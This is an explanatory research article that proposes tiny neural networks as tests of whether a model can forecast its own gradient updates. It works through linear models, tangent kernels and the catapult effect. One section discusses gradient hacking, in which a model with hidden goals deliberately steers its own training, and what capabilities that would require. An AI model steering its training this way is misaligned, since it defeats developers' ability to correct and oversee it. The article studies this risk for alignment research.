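# Small networks with computable gradient effects as tests of whether a model can forecast its own updates

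## What it means for a network to forecast its own update

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the coded words of a sentence, and multiplies and adds them according to its weights to produce other numbers. Training finds useful values for the weights through a long series of small corrections. The network's current weights largely determine how the next correction will change it.

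Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, are interested in whether a network could predict how a training update will change it. A model that could do this would have one of the abilities it would need to steer its own training. In very small networks, researchers can calculate the true effect of an update exactly or almost exactly, then check the network's forecast against it.

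### The gradient step

Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. A common choice starts from the residual, which is the model's output on the training example minus the correct answer, then squares it and halves the result. For each weight there is a slope: the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly and all the others stayed put. The gradient is the full list of slopes, one per weight, and an algorithm known as backpropagation computes the whole list in one sweep backwards through the network. A gradient step then moves every weight against its slope:

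$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\, g$$

Here $w$ is the weight before the step, $g$ is the slope of the loss for that weight, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets how far the weights move. Real training usually averages the gradient over a batch of examples, and popular variants adjust the learning rate as they go. Sinha and colleagues (2017) point out in *Introspection* that the update in those variants is still the gradient times a learning rate.

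The smallest possible network has one weight $w$ and outputs $w$ times its input. Suppose $w$ is 2, and the training example has input 3 and correct answer 9. The model outputs 6, so the residual is −3 and the loss, half the squared residual, is 4.5. The slope of the loss is the residual times the input, or −9, so the loss falls as $w$ rises. With a learning rate of 0.01, the step adds 0.09 to $w$. On the training example, the output rises from 6 to 6.27 and the loss drops to about 3.73. The step also raises the output for an input of 5, which is not in the training data, from 10 to 10.45.

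### Three things a model might forecast

A self-forecast is a model's prediction, made before an update, of how that update will change its own weights, outputs or behaviour. A test of self-forecasting must specify what the model should predict: the change in its weights, the change in its output on some other input after one step, or its behaviour at the end of a training run. In the one-weight model, one step increases the weight by 0.09 and the output for an input of 5 by 0.45. With repeated steps on the same example, $w$ converges from 2 to 3, so the correct forecast for the end of training is that the model will output three times its input.

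These answers require different information. Doubling the learning rate doubles both the weight change and the output change but leaves the end point at 3. Adding a second, conflicting example later in the run changes only the end point.

Researchers have forecast weight changes for a fairly long time, but to speed up training rather than to study self-knowledge. Sinha and colleagues trained a separate network on the weight histories of one task to predict the value a weight would reach many steps later, then used its predictions to jump ahead while training other networks. *Gradient Flow Matching for Learning Update Dynamics in Neural Network Training* (2025) traces this work forward to the Weight Nowcaster Network of Jang and colleagues (2023), which predicts less far ahead and lets training skip steps periodically. *GradReason* (2026), which uses a large language model to propose weight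 updates, reviews several more methods of this kind. In all of them, a separate model makes the forecast. They are decent evidence that a weight's path is regular enough to predict, but they leave open whether a network could predict changes to its own weights.

The change in output is usually more useful to forecast than the change in weights, and a forecaster can get it right without knowing the weight change. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn. Raising either weight by 10% has the same effect on the output, so it is impossible to tell from the output change alone which weight moved.

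For a language model, an output change is a shift in the probabilities of possible next words. *What does a gradient feel like?* (Africa, 2026) gives the example of a correction that raises the probability of "Paris" and lowers that of "London". The paper reports no results, but it proposes adding a gradient to the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt), recording how the output shifts, and training the model to describe the shift. It calls this a virtual step because the weights never change. This differs from a self-forecast because the model receives the gradient and has to interpret it, whereas a self-forecaster would have to work out the effect from the training example alone.

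Behaviour after a whole training run is what developers most want to know, but it is the hardest of the three to forecast because each step starts from weights that earlier steps have changed. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) note in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* that researchers have repeatedly failed to foresee how fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples) would affect unrelated behaviour. They asked language models to forecast such changes in themselves, and the models got the direction right 60% of the time.

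A forecast of this kind differs from a report made after the update, though the two are easy to confuse. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a small add-on module that lets a fine-tuned model answer questions such as how its behaviour changed. The module's task is to read out a change that is already in the weights, whereas a forecaster has only the old weights and any information about the training to come.

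### Gradient hacking and gradient awareness

The alignment concern is called gradient hacking. Hubinger (2019), in *Gradient hacking*, used the term for a model that has its own goals, hides them from its trainers, and deliberately acts so that training updates it in a particular way. A later post, *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples*, defines the idea in two parts, knowledge and influence. The model has knowledge about its possible training trajectories that the training algorithm does not use when choosing updates, and it uses that knowledge to influence where training goes over the medium term. The post's author considers this definition preliminary and has since renamed the broad idea "credit hacking", keeping "gradient hacking" for the narrower case that exploits gradient descent.

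Some self-forecasts are more relevant than others to the knowledge part of the definition. The training algorithm already uses the slope of the loss at the current weights, so a model that could forecast only its next weight change would have no information that the algorithm doesn't use. But the algorithm lowers the loss on the training example without computing how the update changes the answer to an unrelated question. A model that could forecast those side effects would have the kind of information the definition requires.

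Deliberate gradient hacking seems to require such a forecast, because a model needs some idea of which outputs lead to which updates in order to steer them. Africa similarly writes that a model must perceive its gradient, at least roughly, before it can manipulate it. But a model might also have picked up a habit that happens to shape its updates without any forecast, much as a pupil may recite vocabulary because a teacher said to, without any theory of memory. Failure on a self-forecasting test would therefore count against deliberate steering but would not rule out the habitual kind. Success would not be enough for gradient hacking, since the model would also need a preference between possible updates and the ability to bring one of them about.

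Gradient awareness is a weaker notion that covers a model detecting its own updates or choosing actions based on how training will change it. Neither is necessarily sinister; people do the equivalent when they repeat something to remember it. Detecting an update is difficult because the computation that produces an output is the same whether or not an update follows. A self-forecast avoids this problem because it is conditional. The model predicts what a step on a given example would do, so the forecast doesn't depend on whether the step happens.

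Some evidence also suggests, by analogy, that detecting an intervention and counteracting it are separate abilities. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven language models to notice when an experimenter had added a vector to their activations. The best model detected 95.5% of insertions on concepts absent from its training. The researchers then tested five of the models on factual questions, using vectors that pushed towards a wrong answer. All five gave the wrong answer more often than before the detection training, by between 4 and 25 percentage points. An inserted vector is not a gradient step, so this result carries over only loosely, but it is a reason not to assume that a model aware of an intervention is close to being able to control its effects.

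The capabilities a model would need for gradient hacking are mostly unknown. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, call these requirements "understudied". Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, writes that gradient hacking seems to have components that researchers could train for and test. He proposes starting by relaxing some parts of the problem to make the remaining parts as easy as possible. One barrier he gives as an example is that a model may have no access to its own weights.

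### What small networks offer

A small network lets an experimenter remove that barrier directly. Africa rules out feeding the gradient of all the weights to a large model because there are vastly more weights than the model's internal channel has room for, which is why he falls back on the gradient of the activations. With a few hundred weights the whole list fits into an input. (There is a catch in letting a network read every one of its own weights: an ordinary layer that takes in $n$ numbers needs at least $n$ weights of its own to do it, so the list grows as the network tries to read it. Larsen and Kwa, whose formal definition of a gradient hacker has the network take its weights as input, allow it to reuse the same weight in several places.)

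The experimenter can also withhold information from the forecaster. It might be given the training input but not the correct answer, or both of these but not the learning rate, and any loss of accuracy then shows what the forecast depended on. The experimenter also controls what the network knew beforehand. A network that starts from random weights and trains only on an invented task has seen no text about gradient descent, whereas a language model's training text probably included a good deal about both gradient descent and language models. As Geiping (2026) describes in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, this creates a problem for research on introspection, because a model's statements about itself are hard to tell apart from imitation of its training text or from an inference that an outsider could have made.

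The correct answer is also quick to compute in a small network. The experimenter copies the weights, takes the step, measures the outputs and restores the copy, all in a fraction of a second. This speed matters because training a network to forecast itself changes what it is forecasting. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that fine-tuning language models to predict their own behaviour also changed that behaviour, so scoring them against the old behaviour overstated what they knew about themselves. A small network with a forecast head, an added output that states the self-forecast, would have the same problem wherever the head shares weights with the rest of the network, but the experimenter can recompute the true effect after every step. Geiping gives another reason to keep the answers up to date. If the training labels describe a state the model has already left, the model can match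 them only by guessing from its input, so it learns to infer its state from outside when the aim was for it to read that state.

The last advantage is that a tiny network trains in seconds, so an experimenter can train thousands from different random starting points and find out whether a successful forecast is typical or a fluke.

A developer with access to the weights can run one gradient step on a large model and measure how it changed any chosen output, just as with a small one. Repeating whole training runs is harder. Hunter and colleagues carried out 240 runs across their traits, methods and models, but they ran each combination only once, so there is no direct way to tell how much a second run of the same combination would have differed.

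Developers also cannot compute the exact curvature of a large model. Curvature describes how the slopes change as the weights move, and it determines when a first-order forecast, which assumes that outputs change in a straight line with the weights, will go wrong. The complete table of curvature has one entry for every pair of weights. For 1,000 weights that is a million entries, which a laptop handles easily. For a model with 9 billion weights, the size of the smaller ones Hunter and colleagues trained, it is about 80 billion billion. Developers can still compute the curvature along a few chosen directions. Control over prior knowledge is perhaps the hardest advantage of small networks to recover in a large model, because it would mean training the model again from the start on text chosen for the purpose.

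As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a small network forecasts its own gradient step and is compared with an outside predictor that has the same information. Geiping's table of the closest work on language models covers models that describe their behaviour, their internal states or disturbances injected by an experimenter, but none that forecast their own updates. The small-network test is therefore a proposal, and the case for it rests on related work and on being able to calculate the correct answers.

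## One gradient step in a linear model

A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds the results, so its output is the dot product $w \cdot x$ of the weights $w$ and the input $x$. The one-weight network is the smallest case. With more weights, the effect of a gradient step is still simple enough to work out by hand.

### The exact effect on another input

For a training example with input $x$ and correct answer $y$, the residual is $r = w \cdot x - y$. With half the squared residual as the loss, the slope for each weight is again the residual times the matching input number, so the whole gradient is $r\,x$ and one step gives:

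$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\, r\, x$$

Engineers have used this update since 1960 under the name of the Widrow-Hoff rule. The *CS229 Lecture notes*, which derive it in the same way, point out that the size of the update is proportional to the error. To find the effect on some other input $x'$, take the dot product of both sides with $x'$:

$$\text{change in output at } x' = -\eta\, r\,(x \cdot x')$$

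The first-order forecast from this formula is exact at any learning rate because a linear model's output is a linear function of its weights.

Suppose a linear model has weights $w = (1, 2)$ and trains on the input $x = (1, 1)$, whose correct answer is 1, with a learning rate of 0.1. The model outputs 3, so the residual is 2 and the gradient is $(2, 2)$. The step moves the weights to $(0.8, 1.8)$, and the output at $x' = (2, 0)$ falls from 2 to 1.6. The formula gives the same fall, $0.1 \times 2 \times 2 = 0.4$, without requiring the new weights.

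The dot product measures how much the two inputs overlap, and it decides which way the effect carries over. The output at $(1, -1)$ stays at −1, because that input has a dot product of zero with the training input. At $(-1, 0)$ the dot product is negative and the output rises, from −1 to −0.8, although the step lowered the output on the training example. (This dot product is the simplest case of the tangent kernel, which does the same job in a multilayer network.)

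For a batch of $n$ examples, the change at $x'$ is the average of the changes that the examples would have caused separately:

$$\text{change in output at } x' = -\frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,(x_i \cdot x')$$

The effects of different examples can cancel, as happens when we add a second example to the batch with input $(1, 0)$ and correct answer 3. The original model outputs 1 for this input, so the residual is −2. At $x' = (2, 0)$, the first example lowers the output by the same amount that the second raises it, so the output stays at 2. A forecaster who saw only one of the two examples would wrongly predict a change.

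### Many steps on the same loss

If training uses the same batch at every step, the effect of a whole run also has an exact formula. Let $w^*$ be the weights with the lowest loss on the batch, and let $H$ be the curvature, which for this loss is the average over the batch of the products of every pair of input numbers. $H$ doesn't depend on the weights. The gradient at any point is $H(w - w^*)$, so each step multiplies the remaining distance to $w^*$ by the same matrix, and $t$ steps multiply it $t$ times:

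$$w_t - w^* = (I - \eta H)^t\,(w_0 - w^*)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers unchanged. *Why Momentum Really Works* explains the formula by splitting the distance to $w^*$ into components along fixed directions. Each step multiplies each component independently by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature in that direction. For most learning rates, the components in high-curvature directions converge early, and training then slows while the others converge. If $\eta\lambda$ is above 2 in any direction, that component grows and training diverges.

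In the two-example batch the curvatures are about 1.31 and 0.19, so with a learning rate of 0.1 one component of the weights' error shrinks by 13% per step and the other by only 2%. The lowest-loss weights are $(3, -2)$. The first step leaves the output at $(2, 0)$ unchanged at 2, so a forecast of "no change" would be exact for that step. The output then rises to about 2.31 after ten steps and 5.32 after a hundred, and converges to 6, so the same forecast for the whole run would be off by 4.

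*Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators* (2026) and *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) both write out this calculation for a model whose weights all start at zero. In that case, the weights depend only on the training data, the learning rate and the number of steps, so anyone who has these can compute the weights without any information from the model.

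The formula needs a fixed batch. If the examples change from step to step, each step has its own matrix, and a forecaster also needs to know the order in which the examples arrive. (The end point $w^*$ depends on every example in the batch, and influence functions estimate how it would shift if someone removed one and retrained.)

### The logit of a logistic model

A logistic model uses the same weighted sum to choose between two labels, 1 and 0. The sum $z = w \cdot x$ is now called the logit, and an S-shaped curve turns it into the probability of label 1:

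$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A logit of 0 means 50%, and a logit of about 1.39 means 80%. The usual loss is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. Its slope with respect to the logit is $p - 1$ if the label is 1 and $p$ if the label is 0, or $p - y$ in both cases. So the residual keeps its old form, with a probability in place of the raw output, and the effect of one step on the logit at another input is again exact:

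$$\text{change in logit at } x' = -\eta\,(p - y)\,(x \cdot x')$$

The S-curve then converts the logit at $x'$ to a probability, so equal changes in the logit don't produce equal changes in probability. The many-step formula doesn't apply here because the curvature of log loss contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which changes as the model learns. This factor is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and 0.16 at 80%.

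With more than two labels, the model has one logit and one set of weights per label. Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, give the gradient for a neural network's last layer when it has this form. For each label, the gradient is the predicted probability, minus 1 if the label is correct, with the result multiplied by the previous layer's output. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) finds that the gap between predicted and correct probabilities is also a factor in a deep network's one-step change, though the formula there is only a first-order approximation.

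### What a forecaster has to know

A forecaster of the change at $x'$ needs the learning rate, the training input, the correct answer, the input $x'$, and the model's current output on the training input. It also needs the rule, which is the same for every linear model trained with this loss. Of these, only the current output on the training input depends on the particular model.

The individual weights affect the change in output only through that one number. Models with weights $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 0)$ both output 3 on the input $(1, 1)$. If we train both on the same example with that input, their outputs change by the same amount at every input, even though they started with different outputs almost everywhere. At $(2, 0)$, the first model's output falls from 2 to 1.6 and the second's from 6 to 5.6. To forecast the new output as well as the change, the forecaster also needs the current output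 at $x'$.

The same is true of longer runs on a fixed batch with squared error, where the forecaster needs the starting outputs on all the training examples and nothing else about the weights. The model can get these numbers by running itself, and an outside predictor can get them by asking the model for its outputs. A correct self-forecast in a linear model is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge. Most of the work is arithmetic that anyone could do. (It is also arithmetic that a linear forecast head cannot do, because the formula multiplies its inputs together and a linear layer can only add them up.)

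### Without the label, the expected step is zero

Of the items on that list, the correct answer is the one a model is least likely to have in advance. If the model has no other evidence about the label, using its own best guess instead doesn't work.

Suppose a logistic model gives label 1 a probability of 0.8, and suppose this is accurate, so that label 1 really does come up 80% of the time on inputs like this one. If the label is 1, the gradient with respect to the logit is $0.8 - 1 = -0.2$. If the label is 0, the gradient is $+0.8$. The average is:

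$$0.8 \times (-0.2) + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$$

The likely label causes a small step, and the unlikely label causes a step four times as large in the opposite direction. With the learning rate and inputs from before, the logit at $(2, 0)$ would rise by 0.04 with probability 0.8 and fall by 0.16 with probability 0.2, so its expected change is zero.

The balance doesn't depend on the number 0.8 or on the model being linear. For any model that assigns probabilities to labels and changes smoothly with its weights $\theta$, the expected gradient of the log probability is:

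$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y) = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\, \frac{\nabla p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)} = \nabla \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so any change in the weights that raises some of them must lower others by the same total. This is a standard result in statistics, where the gradient of the log probability is called the score. *An Introduction to Modern Statistical Learning* (2022) gives the proof for a model's weights, and *Not All Tasks Quantize Equally* (2026) gives it for the output layer. The result also applies to squared error if the model's output is treated as the mean of a normal distribution from which the correct answer is drawn.

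Cui and Walker (2025) build a method on this result in *Martingale Posteriors from Score Functions*. They start with a model fitted to real data, draw a new data point from the model, take a gradient step on it, and repeat. The expected value of each weight after a step equals its value before, so the sequence is a martingale, but individual runs still move. In one illustration, they estimate an average from 50 observations and then start 200 runs from the same value, 0. By their variance formula, the end points have a standard deviation of about 0.14. Nothing at the start indicates whether a run will go up or down.

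The limit also applies to whole training runs. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) studies a logistic model that takes repeated gradient steps, with a shrinking learning rate, on labels drawn from its own current probabilities. The weights eventually converge, and at every step their expected final value is their current value, so the best forecast of the final model is the current one.

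Someone who expects tomorrow's evidence to make them more confident, on balance, should already be more confident today. Cui and Walker show that a gradient step with a suitable learning rate approximates a rational change of belief to first order.

### Forecasts that are still possible

The result rules out a non-zero forecast of the average step for a model whose only evidence about the label is its own predicted probability. The model in the example can still describe both possible updates, how likely each one is, and which direction is more likely. If it always predicts that its logit will rise, it will be right 80% of the time, so it could score well on a test of direction from its confidence alone. It could not do so on a test that scores the squared error of the forecast, because the best single forecast is zero.

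The size of the update is easier to forecast than its direction. The model can compute the expected square of the logit gradient without the label, as $p(1-p)$, which is 0.16 at a probability of 0.8. At a probability of 0.5, the gradient is either 0.5 or −0.5, depending on the label, so the model could forecast the size exactly but would have to guess the direction.

Ash and colleagues put a forecast of this kind to practical use, in choosing which examples to send to human labellers. They show that the squared length of the last-layer gradient, if the label turns out to be $y$, is

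$$\left(\sum_i p_i^2 + 1 - 2p_y\right) \lVert h \rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the list of numbers from the previous layer. With three labels at 50%, 30% and 20%, the bracket comes to 0.38, 0.78 and 0.98. The model's favourite label always gives the smallest value, so pretending that the favourite is correct gives a guaranteed minimum for the size of the update. Their method picks examples for which this minimum is large and the gradients point in different directions. Across 231 experiments it generally did at least as well as the best of the alternatives. That supports the usefulness of the forecast, though the variety of the chosen examples also contributed.

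The expected change is also zero only for plain gradient steps, and only for weights and logits. In the example, the model's expected probability on the training input falls by about 0.0003, because the S-curve bends. Practical training methods can make the expected change in the weights nonzero too. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step whatever the label is, and momentum carries over part of the previous steps, so a model with information about either could forecast some of its next update. Adam, a popular optimiser, starts by moving each weight by roughly the same amount whether the slope is steep or shallow. At a probability of 0.8, its first step raises the logit four times out of five and lowers it by the same amount otherwise, so the logit rises on average.

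If a model has other evidence about the label, its expected gradient may not be zero. When the true chance of label 1 is $q$, the expected gradient is $p - q$. For example, a model that gives label 1 a probability of 0.8, but is told that the trainer assigned labels by tossing a coin, should forecast an average gradient of $+0.3$ and a falling logit.

Miscalibration, a mismatch between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right, has the same effect. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use the example of a model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. The expected gradient is $+0.1$, so training on those questions will, on average, make the model less confident. But the model could forecast this only if it had some sign that it was overconfident, and it could usually have used that sign to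 give better probabilities.

Training tends to remove these errors for the same reason. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) defines a simple measure of miscalibration and shows that it equals the steepness of the loss with respect to a factor that scales some of the model's probabilities up or down. If the measure isn't zero, rescaling those probabilities would lower the loss, and further training should make that improvement if the model is flexible enough. This argument covers only data like the training data, so a model may still be badly miscalibrated on unfamiliar inputs.

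Nakkiran and colleagues tested models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights on four sets of questions. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration was unreliable in models further trained to follow instructions and in models that reasoned at length before answering. Long passages are a problem even for base models. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) reports that models' text becomes more random as it gets longer, and its measurements suggest that larger models are not much better.

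Instruction-trained models may therefore be able to forecast the direction of an update to some extent without seeing the label. An outside predictor could make the same forecast from a record of a model's past confidence and the correct answers.

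## One gradient step in a small multilayer network

In a multilayer network, the input passes through several weights in turn, and a gradient step changes all of them at once. The smallest network of this kind has two weights, $w$ and $a$, and multiplies its input by both:

$$f(x) = a\,w\,x$$

The output is still linear in the input, but it is no longer linear in the weights, because doubling both weights quadruples the output.

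### The exact effect of a step

For a training example with input $x$ and correct answer $y$, the residual is $r = a w x - y$. The slope of the loss is $r\,w\,x$ for the weight $a$ and $r\,a\,x$ for the weight $w$, so each weight's update depends on the other weight:

$$a_{\text{new}} = a - \eta\, r\, w\, x \qquad w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\, r\, a\, x$$

Multiplying the two new weights together, and then by another input $x'$, gives the new output there:

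$$f_{\text{new}}(x') = f(x') - \eta\, r\,(a^2 + w^2)\,x\,x' + \eta^2 r^2 x^2 f(x')$$

The $\eta$ term is the first-order forecast of the change. The $\eta^2$ term is a correction that appears because both weights change and their changes are multiplied together. There are no other terms, so the formula is exact at any learning rate.

Suppose both weights are 1 and the network trains on the input 1 with a correct answer of 0. The residual is 1, each weight moves to $1 - \eta$, and the output on the training example becomes $(1-\eta)^2$. The first-order forecast is $1 - 2\eta$.

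| Learning rate | Exact new output | First-order forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9801 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | −3 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, the forecast is off by 0.01 on a change of 0.19, or about 5%. A learning rate ten times smaller makes the error a hundred times smaller. At a learning rate of 1, the step brings the output exactly to the correct answer, but the forecast output overshoots to −1. At 2, both weights flip to −1 and the output returns to its starting value, although the forecast is for a large change.

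Extra layers add higher-order terms. With three weights of 1 in a row, the new output is $(1-\eta)^3$, which has corrections in the square and cube of the learning rate. Most nonlinear networks have corrections of every order, but the first-order formula is still useful because it shows what a forecaster has to know.

In the two-weight network, a forecaster needs everything it needed in a linear model, plus $a^2 + w^2$. The network's current outputs don't determine this quantity, because they depend only on the product of the weights. Two networks can therefore give the same output for every input but update differently on the same training example, which is useful for testing self-knowledge. A forecast head that reads the hidden value $w x$ as well as the input and output can recover both weights, and so compute $a^2 + w^2$, as long as none of these values is zero.

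### The tangent kernel

The number that multiplies $-\eta r$ in the first-order forecast is the tangent kernel. In the two-weight network it is

$$K(x, x') = (a^2 + w^2)\,x\,x'$$

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced the name and the general definition. For a network with one output and weights $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$, the kernel is

$$K(x, x') = \sum_p \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial \theta_p}$$

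and the first-order forecast is

$$\text{change in output at } x' \approx -\eta\, r\, K(x, x')$$

The formula follows from the gradient step. Training on $x$ shifts each weight by $-\eta r$ times the slope of the output at $x$ with respect to that weight. Each shift changes the output at $x'$ by the shift times the slope of the output at $x'$ with respect to the same weight. The forecast is the sum of these changes over all the weights. In a linear model, the kernel is the dot product $x \cdot x'$. For a batch, the forecast is the average over its examples. With log loss, the same formula forecasts the change in the logit, using $p - y$ as the residual.

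The kernel shows whether a small gradient step on one input changes the network's output at another. A ReLU passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose we put one between the two weights of the small network. With both weights at 1, the hidden unit is on at an input of 1 and off at an input of −1. Small changes to either weight don't affect the output at −1, so the kernel between the two inputs is zero and a small step on one doesn't change the output at the other. Without the ReLU, the step at a learning rate of 0.1 would have moved the output at −1 to −0.81.

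In a larger ReLU network, the kernel between two inputs depends on which hidden units both inputs activate and how strongly those units connect to the output. These are the network's learned features, so forecasting side effects would require some knowledge of them, unless the kernel were the same regardless of what the network had learned.

### Very wide networks

That exception arises in very wide networks. Consider the two-weight network with $m$ hidden units in place of one, each with its own pair of weights, and divide the sum of their contributions by $\sqrt{m}$ so that the output doesn't grow with width. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, derived the exact effect of a step on this network for a training input of 1 and a correct answer of 0. If $f$ is the output and $K$ is the kernel on the training example, then

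$$f_{\text{new}} = \left(1 - \eta K + \frac{\eta^2 f^2}{m}\right) f \qquad K_{\text{new}} = K + \frac{\eta f^2}{m}\,(\eta K - 4)$$

With $m = 1$, this is the earlier example, in which the output starts at 1 and the kernel at 2. One step at a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the kernel to 1.62. With 1,000 hidden units and the same starting output and kernel, the step lowers the kernel by only 0.0004, and the new output is 0.80001, almost exactly the first-order forecast. Each weight has so little influence on the output that the step barely changes it, but the small changes to all the weights add up to about the same change in output.

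Jacot and colleagues proved a similar result for deep nonlinear networks under this kind of scaling. As the hidden layers grow towards infinite width, the kernel at the start of training stops depending on the random draw of the weights and depends only on the depth, the nonlinear function and the spread of the starting weights. In this limit, called the fixed-kernel regime, the kernel also stays constant during training. In a simulation with four-layer networks, the kernel grew visibly over 200 steps when the hidden layers had 500 units and hardly changed when they had 10,000.

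Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, turned the result into a forecast of whole training runs. If the kernel is fixed, the residuals on the $n$ training examples follow the same formula as in a linear model:

$$r_t = \left(I - \frac{\eta}{n} K\right)^t r_0$$

Here $K$ is the table of kernel values between all pairs of training examples. The starting kernel and starting outputs are enough to calculate the outputs at any later step without training. The researchers compared such forecasts with real training runs, including one in which a network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units was trained on 256 examples to distinguish two kinds of image. The forecasts closely matched both the outputs and how individual weights changed during training.

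In the fixed-kernel regime, the architecture and the data fix the kernel, so a forecaster needs the network's current output on the training input but not its learned features. This is a problem for a test of self-knowledge because, as with a linear model, an outside predictor could query the network for its outputs, calculate the kernel from its design, and forecast as well as the network itself.

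Lee and colleagues found that, at finite width, the outside predictor's forecasts from the infinite-width kernel were slightly less accurate than forecasts from the network's own starting kernel. They explain that the gap between the two kernels shrinks as the inverse square root of the width, while the kernel's drift during training shrinks faster, roughly as the inverse of the width. Over a range of widths, then, information about the particular network improves the forecast, but the most useful information is about its random starting weights rather than anything it has learned since.

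### Networks whose kernel moves

In narrower networks the kernel changes as the weights change, so a forecaster needs up-to-date knowledge of the network. In the two-weight network, the kernel fell by 19% in one step. Using the old kernel to forecast the output after the second step gives $0.81 - 0.1 \times 0.81 \times 2 = 0.648$, but the exact value is about 0.684. Using the new kernel gives 0.679.

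The fixed-kernel result depends on how the network scales its layers' outputs as well as on its width. Under other scalings, even very wide networks keep changing their features. More training data also makes drift more of a problem. Lee and colleagues observed that their forecast error grew with the size of the dataset, though a wider network could offset this. With log loss, the error became much worse late in training if the forecast had already diverged from the network.

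Researchers have disagreed about how many practical networks are close to the fixed-kernel regime. Lee and colleagues thought that "a surprising number" might be, and they got good forecasts for a wide residual network, a standard image-recognition design, trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. But they modified it to have 1,024 channels in every layer and chose learning rates small enough for their approximation to hold. Lewkowycz and colleagues answered that convolutional networks regularly perform much better than their fixed-kernel counterparts, and that practitioners often use learning rates at which a fixed-kernel network would diverge. Their argument seems stronger for ordinary training because it concerns the settings people use.

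A more recent method for reducing the computation needed for training also has to account for a changing kernel. In *Linear Gradient Prediction with Control Variates*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Elenter Litwin (2025) used tangent kernel theory to build a predictor of a network's gradient that takes little compute. It uses the last hidden layer's activations and the residual to estimate the gradient for all the earlier layers. If the kernel stayed fixed, one fit of the predictor would last for all of training. The researchers expected the fit to go out of date at normal learning rates, so they refit the predictor periodically.

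They tested the method on a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and predicted the gradient for three quarters of each batch. With training limited to two hours, the classifier was more accurate throughout than one trained with full gradients, because each step took less compute and it could take more steps. This is only indirect evidence that the predictions were good, since the method corrects them with true gradients from the remaining quarter. But it suggests that a simple formula, if repeatedly refitted, can use a network's last layer to predict a useful part of its next update.

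### Large steps and the catapult effect

A first-order forecast can also fail because the step is too large. Training a linear model diverges if the curvature in any direction is above $2/\eta$. A fixed-kernel forecast for a multilayer network diverges if the largest eigenvalue of the kernel table is above the same threshold. For squared error, this eigenvalue equals the network's largest curvature when the residuals are zero and is usually close to it otherwise.

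Real networks often survive above the threshold. Lewkowycz and colleagues explained why with the wide two-layer network from earlier. Take 1,000 hidden units, a starting output of 1 and a starting kernel of 2, and raise the learning rate to 1.5. The threshold $2/\eta$ is now 1.33, which is below the kernel. A fixed-kernel forecast multiplies the output by −2 at every step, while the exact formulas give a different outcome:

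| Step | Fixed-kernel forecast | Exact output | Exact kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | −2 | −2.0 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 1.99 |
| 3 | −8 | −7.8 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 16 | 14.1 | 1.87 |
| 5 | −32 | −19.2 | 1.52 |
| 6 | 64 | 8.6 | 0.56 |
| 7 | −128 | 2.7 | 0.22 |

For three steps the forecast is nearly right. Then the output becomes so large that the terms divided by 1,000 are no longer negligible. They reduce the kernel until it falls below the threshold, and the output then shrinks towards the correct answer of 0. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect, because training is thrown from a steep region into a flatter one.

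Remeasuring the kernel at every step doesn't fully correct the first-order forecast. From step 5, the forecast for the next output is 24.6, nearly three times the true value. First-order forecasts are accurate again once the catapult is over; from step 7, the forecast is 1.86 and the exact output is 1.90.

In this model the catapult happens at learning rates between $2/\lambda_0$ and $4/\lambda_0$, where $\lambda_0$ is the kernel's largest eigenvalue at the start of training. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) compares the lower limit to a phase transition, because the change in behaviour becomes sharper as the network gets wider.

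Lewkowycz and colleagues then looked for the effect in realistic networks trained with squared error. In a network with three hidden layers that learned to read handwritten digits, they put the threshold at a learning rate of 6.25. Below it, the kernel's largest eigenvalue stayed constant. Above it, the loss rose and fell again in fewer than ten steps, and the eigenvalue settled below $2/\eta$. ReLU networks could be trained at learning rates up to about $12/\lambda_0$, three times the model's upper limit, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

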